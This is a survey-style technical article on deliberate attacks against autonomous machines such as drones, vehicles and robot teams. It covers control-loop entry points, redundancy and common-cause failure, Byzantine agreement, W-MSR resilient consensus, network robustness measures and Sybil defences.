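# Deliberate attacks on autonomous systems, and the designs meant to withstand them

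## Random faults and deliberate attacks

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots, crewless ships and software agents. Engineers know a good deal about keeping such systems running when parts wear out, readings drift or messages go missing. They duplicate components, filter out noise and add simpler controllers as backups. Most of these protections assume that faults hit parts at random and that two separate parts seldom fail at the same time.

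A deliberate attack, which is an action meant to make a system fail or misbehave, breaks that assumption. An attacker can look for the most important part, hit several parts together, and try something else if a defence stops the first attempt. A protection with an excellent record against wear and weather may therefore be useless against an attacker.

### The control loop and its entry points

Very different autonomous machines share one basic structure. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of robot teams, divides it into three parts: perception builds an internal picture of the world from sensor data, planning turns that picture into a course of action, and control carries the action out. The sensors then pick up how the action changed the world, and the cycle repeats.

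Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of fault tolerance in machines that couple computers to physical processes, writes the loop as three equations, with k counting the time steps:

x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), w(k) )

y(k) = h( x(k), v(k) )

u(k) = π( x̂(k), r(k) )

Here x(k) is the true state of the machine, for instance a drone's position, speed and tilt. The function f represents the physics, giving the next state from the current state, the command u(k) to the motors, and a disturbance w(k) such as wind. The sensors, h, produce a reading y(k) from the true state and some noise v(k). The controller π then computes a command from the current goal or order r(k) and the state estimate x̂(k), which is the system's running calculation of its own position, speed and surroundings.

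The controller in the last equation uses only the estimated state, not the true state, so anyone who can shift the estimate can steer the machine without tampering with its motors or software.

Bulusu lists the places where a fault or an attack can enter: the functions f, h and π, the signals w, v, u and y, and the timing of the information moving between them. The list should also include r(k), the incoming order, because a person who can impersonate the operator doesn't need to deceive a sensor. The table below pairs ordinary faults with attacks at each part of the loop, mostly using Bulusu's examples.

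| Part of the loop | Fault without an attacker | Attack on the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process | A new payload changes how a drone handles | Someone alters the load on purpose |
| Sensors | Drift, noise, wear | False satellite navigation signals; phantom obstacles in lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses |
| Estimator | Noise that does not follow the assumed distribution | Errors shaped to look like the assumed noise |
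| Controller | Settings that no longer fit the machine | Tampering with the settings |
| Firmware and chips | A task overruns its time slot | A voltage glitch makes a chip skip an instruction |
| Network | Delays and lost messages | Replayed messages; forged steering or braking commands |

A random fault and a deliberate attack may result in the same wrong number reaching the controller. The attacker's advantage is being able to choose the number and where and when to introduce it.

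### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use a vocabulary from computing to trace a wrong number from its source to a crash. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines its three main terms. A failure is the event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

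Bulusu describes an attack on drones that follows the chain from fault to error to failure. A gyroscope chip measures rotation with a tiny vibrating structure, and a tone at the right pitch makes that structure resonate. The chip then outputs a reading for a rotation that is not happening, which is the fault. The false reading makes the state estimate wrong, which is the error. The controller corrects for a tilt that does not exist and the drone loses its balance, which is the failure. The same chain also occurs between components inside the drone, because the failure of one component (the gyroscope) is a fault for the next component that relies on it (the estimator).

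The tone would not have affected a chip that did not resonate. Avizienis and colleagues call this kind of internal fault, which allows an external fault to do harm, a vulnerability, and they hold that an external fault cannot cause an error without one. An error does not always lead to a failure, because the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or a redundant part may supply the right one. Designers can therefore break the chain from fault to failure at several points.

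In their 2004 scheme, Avizienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, including whether the fault arises inside or outside the system, whether a person or nature causes it, and whether that person intends harm. Each criterion has two options, which gives 256 combinations. They judge 31 of these likely, and six of the 31 are malicious. Two of the six enter during development, for example as a Trojan horse, a harmful function hidden in software that looks useful. The other four occur while the system is in service, as viruses and worms or as attempts at intrusion. They call a malicious fault from outside the system an attack.

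Specialists in dependable computing began classifying malicious faults with physical ones, such as those caused by rust and radiation, because they were solving only part of their problem if they left malicious faults out. Both kinds enter a system through an existing weakness, such as a software flaw that an intruder uses or poor shielding that lets radiation through. But they differ in where, in what combinations and how often they occur.

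### How an attack differs from a random fault

Attackers aim at the weakest point. How much this matters depends on how unequal the parts of a system are. In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási measured this effect in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, using two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had links placed at random, so most nodes had about the same number. The other, a "scale-free" network, grew node by node, with new nodes more likely to link to those that already had many links. This produced a few very well-connected hubs and thousands of nodes with hardly any links. The physicists removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

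Randomly removing 5% of the nodes left path lengths in the scale-free network unchanged. Most nodes there have few links, so a node picked at random is almost always one that paths between other nodes don't depend on. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the path length. In the evenly linked network, the method of picking made no substantial difference because there were no hubs.

Albert and colleagues also looked for the point at which each network breaks apart. The evenly linked network broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes. The scale-free network broke up at about 18% under attack. Under random removal it shrank as single nodes came off, with only a faint sign of a breaking point near 75%. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5% had no effect on path length, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Under attack, the map broke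 up at about 3% and a sample of 325,729 web pages at 6.7%. These figures come from the preprint. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* to its published version in January 2001.

Engineers objected to the picture of the Internet that many readers took from this work. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, showed that two networks can have the same number of links at each node and still be arranged in completely different ways. A router can handle only so much traffic, so one with very many links must give each of them little capacity. Operators therefore put such routers at the edge, where they connect local users, and build the core from a few fast, long-distance links. Removing a highly connected router at the edge does only local damage. The objection doesn't affect the calculations on artificial networks, and it concerns individual routers,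 whereas each node in the earlier study's Internet map was a whole network. But it does show that counting links is a poor way to find the part whose loss would do the most damage, because that depends on what each part does.

These findings are about the structure of networks and apply to a drone or a car only by analogy, so the percentages do not carry over. They are still a reason for caution about test and service records. A system can survive thousands of random failures, and its record will contain almost nothing about its few critical parts, because random failures seldom affect them.

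Coordination across parts does more damage still, since it defeats the most common protection of all, which is to have more than one of everything. Suppose that a vehicle carries three sensors for the same quantity and goes by the majority. Each sensor fails with probability p = 0.001 in a given period, independently of the other two. The vote can go wrong only if at least two fail, and the probability of that is

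3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

about 3 in a million, which is more than 300 times better than a single sensor. Now let one false signal reach all three. They agree with one another, the vote is unanimous, and the result is wrong every time. Adding two more sensors of the same type would bring the random figure down to about 1 in 100 million. It would do nothing about the false signal.

The calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults from related faults, which have a common cause and tend to produce errors so similar that comparing the parts cannot reveal them. Common-cause failure, the loss of several supposedly independent parts to one cause, also happens without an attacker, and it can dominate the total risk even when it is rare. If a shared cause knocks out all three sensors once in 100,000 periods, the total risk rises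 from 3 in a million to about 13 in a million.

An attacker can deliberately create a single cause that makes several sensors fail together. This is harder when the sensors work on different physical principles, because a false radio signal cannot change a wheel sensor's reading. But the added protection is smaller against an attacker than against random faults. If two sensors each have a 0.001 probability of failing independently, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, a thousand times lower than for one. An attacker who knows how to falsify both the radio signal and the wheel sensor's reading needs only the effort of the first plus the effort of the second.

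Attackers also adapt to the defence, whereas a random disturbance such as a gust of wind does not. Prorok and colleagues use this trait to distinguish what they call targeted stressors. Such a stressor has a goal, often depends on the robots themselves, and can change when they change. It need not be hostile; they give the example of human drivers who compete with automated vehicles for space on the road. Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, found that designers had built most defences for learned image classifiers around a known attack, and that these defences offered little or no guarantee once the attacker changed strategy even slightly.

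This undermines the usual way of estimating risk, and the figure of 3 in a million has no counterpart for deliberate attacks. A bearing's failure rate last year is a fair guide to next year's, but the rate of successful attacks depends on the defences and attackers of the time, and both will have changed. Avizienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that specialists considered evaluating security against intentional faults unfeasible, or its results not significant, because there was no accepted basis for it in probability theory.

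### Robustness and resilience

If attackers adapt, designers cannot list every disturbance in advance, and many authors now distinguish robustness from resilience, which older writing treated as one property. Prorok and colleagues define robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions without any change in the system's structure. It applies to uncertainty that the designer has modelled, such as noise of a known kind or disturbances up to a stated size. They define resilience as the ability to withstand or overcome disturbances that nobody modelled. A resilient system does this by reorganising itself to preserve some useful function, even if it becomes less efficient.

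Prorok and colleagues express the difference as an optimisation problem. Let φ describe the disturbance, x the system's own decisions, and J the performance. A "pre-operative" method fixes φ in advance and chooses x to maximise J(x | φ). A team of robots designed this way to withstand five hostile members takes the same precautions even when there are none. An "intra-operative" method revises both φ and x during operation, so the system can take precautions when a disturbance appears. A "post-operative" method learns a better φ afterwards from recorded data. Prorok and colleagues argue that the pre-operative method can never deal with a disturbance outside the designer's model. This is nearly true by definition, but it is a reason not to rely on thorough design alone.

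Doyle and collaborators argue that maximising robustness leads to fragility. In a simple linear feedback system, reducing error in one range of frequencies increases it in another. A controller tuned hard against the disturbances its designer expected is therefore more sensitive at other frequencies, and an attacker who studies it can find out which ones.

Other authors define robustness and resilience differently. Avizienis and colleagues list resilience only as a synonym of fault tolerance and define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which would put every outside attack under robustness. Laprie later described resilience as "the persistence of dependability when facing change". *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (Berger, Eichhammer and colleagues, 2021), which reviews work on networks of connected devices, quotes this definition among many others and reports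 that many papers call a system resilient without defining the term. Bagchi and colleagues speak of "resilience by design" against quantifiable disturbances, and Prorok would count much of that as robustness.

For attacks, the most important distinction is whether the designer foresaw the disturbance. Robustness means keeping performance within bounds under disturbances anticipated in the design, while resilience means keeping or regaining essential function after a disruption, including one that nobody foresaw. Resilience is harder to measure than robustness, and Prorok and colleagues list its measurement as an open problem.

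### Attacker models

Designers who want to promise anything about an attack have to specify an attacker model, which states what the attacker knows, can reach and can change. In the three-sensor vehicle, the majority vote defeats an attacker who knows the whole design and can open up any one sensor and make it report any value, as long as the other two sensors work. The vote gives no protection against an attacker who has never seen the design and cannot touch the vehicle, but owns a transmitter that all three sensors pick up. Neither attacker is simply stronger than the other, and "secure against a compromised sensor" would be a true description of the vehicle in both cases.

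Every guarantee against attack is therefore conditional. Avizienis and colleagues make a similar point about fault tolerance in general, that the faults a system can tolerate depend on the fault assumption behind its design. They note that protection can fall short because the mechanism contains a mistake and fails against the faults it was built for. Even a flawless mechanism can fall short if the assumption is false, because parts fail in ways nobody assumed or fail together when the designer took them to be independent. More testing against the assumed faults will reveal mistakes in the mechanism but never a false assumption.

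Assumptions about what the attacker knows have proved especially risky. Bagchi and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers by people with no access to the classifier's internals or training data. The attackers queried the classifier, trained a copy on its answers, and used the copy to work out misleading inputs. Those inputs were highly likely to fool the original too. A threat model that assumes the attacker has no inside knowledge is therefore of little use if the attacker can get an adequate substitute through queries.

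Designers have reasons not to assume the worst about everything. Bagchi and colleagues point out that there is no hope of resilience beyond the fundamental limits of the learning model against an attacker who has full knowledge of a learned system and its defence, and unlimited computing power. A less extreme assumption is that some components are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily and send conflicting information to different peers. Avizienis and colleagues observe that this assumption covers more of what can really happen, but needs more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, which can make the system less dependable overall.

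So a designer has to choose, and each choice covers only part of the control loop. In one of Bulusu's examples, a controller proven to tolerate noise up to a certain size may still lose stability if someone delays its messages. A monitor that checks whether software is following its permitted paths will not detect a problem when that software correctly processes a false sensor reading.

### Four aims of defence

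Defences aim to prevent attacks, detect them, tolerate them and recover from them. Avizienis and colleagues instead divide the field into fault prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting, and treat detection and recovery as steps within tolerance. For attacks it helps to treat detection, tolerance and recovery separately, because a system can achieve one without the others.

Prevention keeps an attack out of the system or removes the vulnerability it exploits. The traditional tools are cryptography and firewalls. They can't stop a sound wave from shaking a gyroscope, because the attack acts physically on the sensor and sends no message to authenticate.

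Detection means noticing an error before it becomes a failure, usually by comparing a sensor reading with the value predicted from the state estimate. The difference is called the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real error, and a careful attacker tries to keep the residual just under the threshold.

A system tolerates an attack if it keeps delivering correct service during it, as the majority vote does when one sensor gives false readings. Avizienis and colleagues warn that a system that masks faults can also hide the gradual loss of its spare parts, so that it seems to be working normally until the last one fails. If a system tolerates attacks without detecting them, an attacker has time to compromise its sensors one by one.

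Recovery brings the system back to an acceptable state after the damage. A computer can often return to a saved copy of an earlier state. A vehicle can restore its software this way but not its position on the road, so it tends to recover by handing over to a simpler, trusted fallback controller or by making a safe stop, such as pulling over. A safe stop is usually a good response to random faults. In an attack, it may be what the attacker wanted, since halting a service is one of attackers' standard goals. If a machine stops whenever it detects trouble, anyone who can cause trouble can stop it.

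## From 1956: redundant parts and dishonest team members

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. The work began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956. Von Neumann treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, as important as its intended logic, rather than an outside accident. His machines are circuits of simple components, and Gács (1986) notes that each component in the model has a constant probability of failure.

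One of these components is the majority organ, which takes three inputs and passes on the value that at least two of them share. The organ can fail too. Suppose that it gives the wrong output with probability ε, and that each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Most of the inputs are then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, the same expression as for the vote among three sensors. The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the organ works, or if most inputs are right and the organ fails. Together these give

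η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1% and inputs that are wrong 10% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to about 1.1%. Further rounds gain almost nothing, because the result cannot be more reliable than the last organ. Each round also needs three separate copies of everything before it, so the number of parts roughly triples every time. If the organs fail more than one time in six, voting cannot keep the error from rising towards 50% as rounds are added.

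Von Neumann got past this limit by giving up the single output wire. In multiplexing, a bundle of wires carries each signal, and the message is whatever most of the wires carry, so a few failed parts spoil only a few wires. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises the result that enough redundancy drives the probability of error to zero. As with the three sensors, this holds only if the parts fail independently.

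### Programs that fail together

Treating failures as independent is often a fair approximation for hardware that wears out. Software doesn't wear out, and three copies of one program will fail on the same inputs. N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, was meant to solve this. Separate teams write N programs to one specification, all N run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output.

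Two-program systems were in service by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong, so these systems could only detect a fault and switch to a safe state, and they could miss the fault if both programs made the same mistake.

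*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

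Individually the programs were very good. Twenty-three of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the other four were right on more than 99%. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing eight or more together even once in a million tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes their conclusion together with a warning about its many caveats.

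A program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, and 240 of those were intermediate values, so a shared failure did not always mean a shared wrong decision about the launch. The programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, and all worked on the same problem. Still, Knight and Leveson's explanation does not apply only to students. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately. When asked which parts had given them the most trouble, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

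The result means that multiplying the versions' failure rates gives too optimistic an estimate, perhaps by a lot, though using several versions can still help. Shared failures matter more under attack than their rarity in random tests suggests, because an attacker can search for an input that causes one and needs to find it only once.

Interest in the method has returned because language models have made programs cheap to produce, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. The question from 1986 applies to these versions too. Those written by a single model come from the same training data, so there is reason to expect shared mistakes until somebody measures them.

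### The Byzantine generals problem

A majority vote also needs something trustworthy to count the votes. Three sensors in a car report to one computer, which sees all three numbers. A team of robots may have no such computer, so each robot decides from the messages it receives, and a dishonest member can send "left" to one robot and "right" to another.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease gave this difficulty its standard form in 1982, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander gave.

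This is impossible with three members, one of which is a liar, if messages are unsigned. For example, a lead drone might have two followers, A and B, which can tell each other what they heard.

1. Suppose that the leader is honest and orders "left" to both, but B lies and tells A that it heard "right". A now has "left" from the leader and "right" from B. Since the leader is honest, A must go left.
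2. Suppose instead that the leader is the liar and sends "left" to A and "right" to B. B truthfully tells A that it heard "right". A holds exactly the same two messages as before and cannot tell the two situations apart, so it goes left again.
3. In that same situation B has "right" from the leader and "left" from A. To B this looks just like an honest leader ordering "right" while A lies, so B must go right.
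4. The two honest drones have gone different ways.

The problem remains however the drones weigh their messages, so a better decision rule won't help. More rounds of messages won't help either, because the liar can keep inventing messages that make the situations look alike.

A fourth drone solves the problem. Each of the three followers tells the other two what the leader told it, then goes by the majority of the three values it has. If one follower lies, each honest follower still gets the leader's order twice, once from the leader and once from the other honest follower, and these outvote the lie. If the leader lies, all three followers are honest, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same decision.

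In general, a team needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f liars. If it has only 3f, it can be divided into three equal camps, and the three-drone argument applies to the camps. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) gives the full condition for exact agreement, which is n ≥ 3f + 1 members and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. At 2f + 1, any two members that are not directly linked have at least 2f + 1 separate routes between them, so the honest routes outnumber those with a liar on them.

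The result changes if members sign their messages with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In step 1, B could no longer claim that the leader had ordered "right", because it would have no signed order to show. In step 2, A and B would show each other conflicting orders, both signed by the leader. They would then know that the leader had lied and could use a default they had agreed beforehand. Honest members can reach agreement despite any number of liars, as long as their messages to each other arrive within a known time.

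Signatures protect only the record of who sent what. A robot can sign a false sensor reading, and an attacker who takes over a robot usually gets its signing key too.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

Many robot teams need only approximate agreement on a value, such as a heading, a meeting point or an estimate of some quantity in the area they cover, rather than exact agreement on an order. Exact agreement may also be impossible, since Yuan and Ishii report that even one misbehaving member can prevent it when members update deterministically and without a common clock.

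The usual method is averaging. Each robot sends its current value to its neighbours (the robots within communication range), then replaces that value with a weighted average of its own and theirs. In a connected network of honest robots, repeated averaging brings them all to a common value within the range of the starting values.

One robot that never updates its value can make this process fail. Suppose an honest robot starts at 0 and its only neighbour always reports 100. With equal weights, the honest robot moves to 50, then 75, then 87.5, halving the remaining gap each time. The same happens in a large team, only more slowly. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* that a single such robot can lead the whole network to a value arbitrarily far from where the others began. A robot whose program has frozen can do this as well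 as a hostile one.

Designers could try to identify the dishonest robot and cut it off. In *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024) consider this hard in large networks, because each robot has to handle a great deal of information about the others. LeBlanc and colleagues devised the main alternative, the Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR) algorithm, which uses only the values a robot receives from its neighbours and does not identify the dishonest robot.

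The designer first picks a number F, the most liars that the rule should withstand. At each step a robot does the following:

1. It sorts the values from its neighbours together with its own.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are F or fewer. Among the values below its own, it discards the F lowest in the same way.
3. It averages what is left, always including its own value.

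Suppose F = 1 and a robot with a value of 5 receives 4, 5, 6 and 100 from its neighbours. Plain averaging gives (5 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 100) / 5 = 24. Under W-MSR, the robot discards 100, the highest value above its own, and 4, the only value below. Its new value is (5 + 5 + 6) / 3, or about 5.3.

The robot ignored the neighbour reporting 4, which was presumably honest, because it discards extreme values without knowing who is lying. A liar also gains little by telling a subtler lie. Suppose a lie above the robot's own value survives the cut. The robot must have discarded F other values at least as high. At most F neighbours are liars, and one of them told the surviving lie, so at least one discarded value came from an honest robot. The surviving lie is therefore no higher than a value an honest robot reported. The same reasoning applies to lies below the robot's own value, so no honest robot can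 leave the range in which the honest robots started.

Liars can still shift the result within that range. They can do little damage if the honest robots' initial headings are between 10 and 20 degrees, but they can do much more if those headings are scattered all round the compass. If a false signal has misled all the honest robots in the same way, they will agree on the wrong value even with no liar in the team.

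### Which networks are good enough

Staying inside the honest range doesn't guarantee agreement, because discarding values can split a team. Suppose a team has two squads of ten robots, and each robot hears the other nine in its squad and exactly one in the other squad. The first squad starts at 0, the second starts at 10, and every robot uses W-MSR with F = 1. Each robot in the first squad sees a single 10, discards it as the highest value, and stays at 0. Each robot in the second squad likewise discards the single 0 it sees and stays at 10. The squads never agree, even though there is no attacker and disconnecting the network would require removing ten robots.

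Ordinary connectivity is therefore the wrong measure. What matters is whether enough robots in a group hear enough values from outside it. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, set out the definitions that replaced it. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one group contains a robot that hears from r or more robots outside its group. The two squads are only 1-robust. The finer measure, (r,s)-robustness, requires that for every such pair at least one of these holds:

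- every robot in the first group hears from at least r robots outside its group;
- every robot in the second group does;
- the two groups together contain at least s robots that do.

The level that a team needs depends on where the attackers may be and whether they can send different values to different neighbours. Specialists call a robot "malicious" if it ignores the rule but sends the same value to everyone, and "Byzantine" if it may also send conflicting values. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) explain in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* that this distinction depends on the communication hardware. Separate point-to-point links let an attacker send inconsistent values, while all neighbours hear the same value in a wireless broadcast.

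If at most F robots in the whole network are malicious, W-MSR works if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust. A robot with F + 1 outside values cannot discard them all if they lie on the same side of its own value. Requiring F + 1 such robots ensures that at least one is honest and will move.

If each robot's neighbourhood may contain up to F malicious robots, the whole team can contain many more than F. Usevitch and Panagou give (2F+1)-robustness as sufficient for this case. Up to F of a robot's 2F + 1 outside neighbours may be malicious, which leaves at least F + 1 honest ones. The same level suffices when the whole network contains F Byzantine robots, which can send conflicting values to different neighbours. For a single attacker, the requirement therefore rises from (2,2)-robust to 3-robust if the attacker is Byzantine.

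All of these guarantees depend on the choice of F. Yuan and Ishii describe it as the operator's level of caution, set from past experience, perhaps with some margin. Past experience is a weak guide to deliberate attacks, and malware that spreads from robot to robot could push the number of compromised robots above whatever F the designer chose.

Checking a network is also hard. The definition covers every pair of separate groups, and the number of pairs grows rapidly with the size of the team: 28,501 for ten robots, about 1.7 billion for 20 and about 100 trillion for 30. Usevitch and Panagou report that finding the robustness of an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and that deciding whether it reaches a given level is coNP-complete. One bad pair of groups is enough to prove quickly that a network falls short, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm in every case that no bad pair exists.

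Designers can avoid the check by using a layout whose robustness they already know. Usevitch and Panagou analyse one in which the robots form a ring in the communication network (not necessarily in space) and each robot hears from the k robots before it. They prove that such a network is at least k/2-robust, rounded up, regardless of the number of robots. Withstanding one malicious robot in every neighbourhood requires k = 5, and withstanding two requires k = 9.

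Saulnier and colleagues use a layout that many robot teams already have. When robots divide up an area, each often takes its Voronoi cell, the points closer to it than to any other robot. Linking robots whose cells touch gives a (2,2)-robust network, which can tolerate one malicious robot. If each robot also links to its neighbours' neighbours, the network becomes (3,3)-robust and can tolerate two malicious robots in total, or one in each robot's neighbourhood.

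Their simulation of 100 robots with two attackers shows that extra links can make a network more vulnerable. With plain averaging, the honest robots neither agreed nor stayed within the safe range. With W-MSR set to F = 1, which is too low for two attackers, the honest robots on the simpler network still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them had both attackers as neighbours. On the denser network, with the same setting, they converged towards one attacker's value, because the added links had given more robots both attackers as neighbours and the rule was set to handle only one.

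Yuan and Ishii instead let robots relay messages over several hops, which reduces the number of direct links a team needs. But a malicious relay can alter the values it passes on as well as its own, so one attacker may produce many false values. Their version of the rule therefore uses the path each message took to discard the extreme values that f robots could together have produced. It relies on attackers being unable to disguise those paths, and Yuan and Ishii suggest digital signatures as one way for a robot to confirm which neighbour sent a message.

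### Keeping a moving team connected

Moving robots keep making and breaking links, so a network that was robust at the start may not be robust a minute later. Designers can fix the links in advance and forbid any movement that would break them, but the team then has trouble getting through a corridor.

In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, Lee and Panagou (2024) let the links change and protect only the level of robustness. They consider teams in which several leaders broadcast a reference value that the followers must adopt. The condition for this case is strong r-robustness, which requires every group of followers to include a robot with at least r neighbours outside the group. It is much easier to check than the general kind of robustness. The check starts by marking the leaders, then repeatedly marks any follower with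 at least r marked neighbours. The network passes if every follower ends up marked.

Lee and Panagou turn this test into a smooth function of the robots' positions that stays positive while the network is robust enough. The controller then changes each robot's planned motion only as much as needed to keep the function positive. In one simulation, the leaders were instructed to spread out in different directions. They stopped when the network's robustness was about to fall below the required level, and the followers gathered in the centre.

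In two obstacle courses, a simulated team of 15 reached the exits in about 12 seconds. Controllers that preserved a fixed set of links failed in 36 of 50 attempts on one course and 18 of 50 on the other, and averaged more than 45 seconds when they succeeded. Lee and Panagou also flew eight small drones, one of them malicious, and the honest followers matched the leaders' value. But a single computer on the ground calculated every drone's movements, using positions from a motion-capture system, so an attacker who reached that computer could bypass the consensus rule.

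The follow-up removes the central computer. In *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, Lee and Panagou (2025) prove that W-MSR works against F malicious robots in a team of n if every honest robot always has at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours (n/2 is rounded down). A robot can count its own neighbours, so it can enforce this condition from local information.

This simple check requires each robot to have many neighbours. In their simulation with n = 11 and F = 2, each honest robot had to stay in range of seven of the other ten. In a team of 100 with one attacker, each would need 51 neighbours. A Voronoi network gives the same protection, and its robots average fewer than six neighbours because its links can be drawn on a flat map without crossing. The neighbour count is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a team that uses it has to stay bunched together, so it can't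 spread out to cover a wide area.

Attackers can make the bunching worse. The robots report to each other how well connected they are. In one of the 2025 simulations, the malicious robots understated their figures, so the honest robots moved closer to help them and the whole formation tightened. When the malicious robots overstated their figures, the team spread out and one malicious robot dropped below seven neighbours. The honest robots reached agreement in both cases.

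| Test | Team | Attackers | Share | Result for the honest robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saulnier and colleagues, Voronoi network, F = 1 | 100, simulated | 2 | 2% | Agreed on a safe value, though F was too low |
| Same, with neighbours' neighbours linked | 100, simulated | 2 | 2% | Drawn towards one attacker's value |
| Lee and Panagou (2024), leaders spreading out | 14, simulated | 2 | 14% | Followers matched the honest leaders |
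| Same, obstacle courses | 15, simulated | 1 | 7% | Followers matched the leaders |
| Same, flight test | 8 drones | 1 | 13% | Followers matched the leaders |
| Lee and Panagou (2025), no central computer | 11, simulated | 2 | 18% | Agreed on a safe value |

The attackers in the Lee and Panagou tests used a weak strategy of sending random values. This matters little for agreement itself, because the proofs cover any values a malicious robot might send. The proofs' assumptions are more doubtful. In the 2025 work, malicious robots lie but move just as honest ones do, never ram others, and may each misstate their connectivity only by a constant amount. Lee and Panagou leave other strategies and physical attacks to future work.

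### One attacker with many names

Every limit in this section is based on the number of members, so an attacker can try to defeat it by being counted more than once. In a Sybil attack, one robot sends messages under many invented identities. In the earlier example, a robot has value 5 and neighbours at 4, 5 and 6. Suppose an attacker also reports 100 to it under three names. With F = 1, the robot discards the 4 and one of the 100s, then averages 5, 5, 6, 100 and 100 to get 43.2. Raising F to 3 would remove all three false values and give about 5.3, but the attacker could then invent a fourth name, and one 100 would remain in the average.

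Signatures help if a trusted party issues one key to each real robot before the mission, but not if anyone can join with a new key, as may happen when a team takes in unfamiliar robots along the way.

Stephanie Gil and co-authors proposed checking identity from radio signals instead, which requires no keys. A transmission reaches the receiver directly and also by reflection from walls and objects, so it arrives from several directions with different strengths. This pattern depends on the transmitter's location, so robots in different places produce different patterns. If an attacker invents ten robots and transmits for all of them through one antenna, their patterns are nearly the same. The receiver compares the patterns to estimate how far to trust each identity, and gives suspicious ones less weight in the team's decisions. Gil's group tested the method on flying and wheeled robots with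 ordinary Wi-Fi radios.

The check detects when several names share one transmitter, but it doesn't test whether a message is true. A real robot that lies under its own name passes, so a team would still need W-MSR or something similar. An attacker with radios in several places could also produce several patterns, though they would need extra equipment for each extra identity.

Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and co-authors use a blockchain to make invented identities unprofitable. A blockchain is a shared list of records, grouped into blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change earlier records unnoticed. In their simulations, a swarm of robots estimates what share of a floor is white. A program stored on the blockchain collects the robots' estimates, rejects those far from the rest and updates the common value. Sending an estimate costs tokens,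 and a robot gets tokens back if the program accepts its estimate. New identities start without tokens, so they cannot send estimates, and a robot that keeps sending false estimates runs out of tokens.

Rejecting outliers has the same drawback as discarding extremes under W-MSR, since an honest robot on an unusual patch of floor looks like a dishonest one. The robots must also store the chain, exchange blocks and do the computing that keeps it secure, all on battery power. In blockchains that choose the valid record by computing work, an attacker with more computing power than the rest of the swarm could still take control of the record. A swarm that splits into groups out of radio contact will build separate chains and have to discard part of one when the groups meet again.

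## From 2000: false data in control loops

Engineers have tested sensor readings for faults since at least the 1970s. Two attacks on industrial plants, one in Australia and one in Iran, showed why they also needed to consider deliberate tampering with control systems. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) cites both attacks as evidence that control systems need their own defences.

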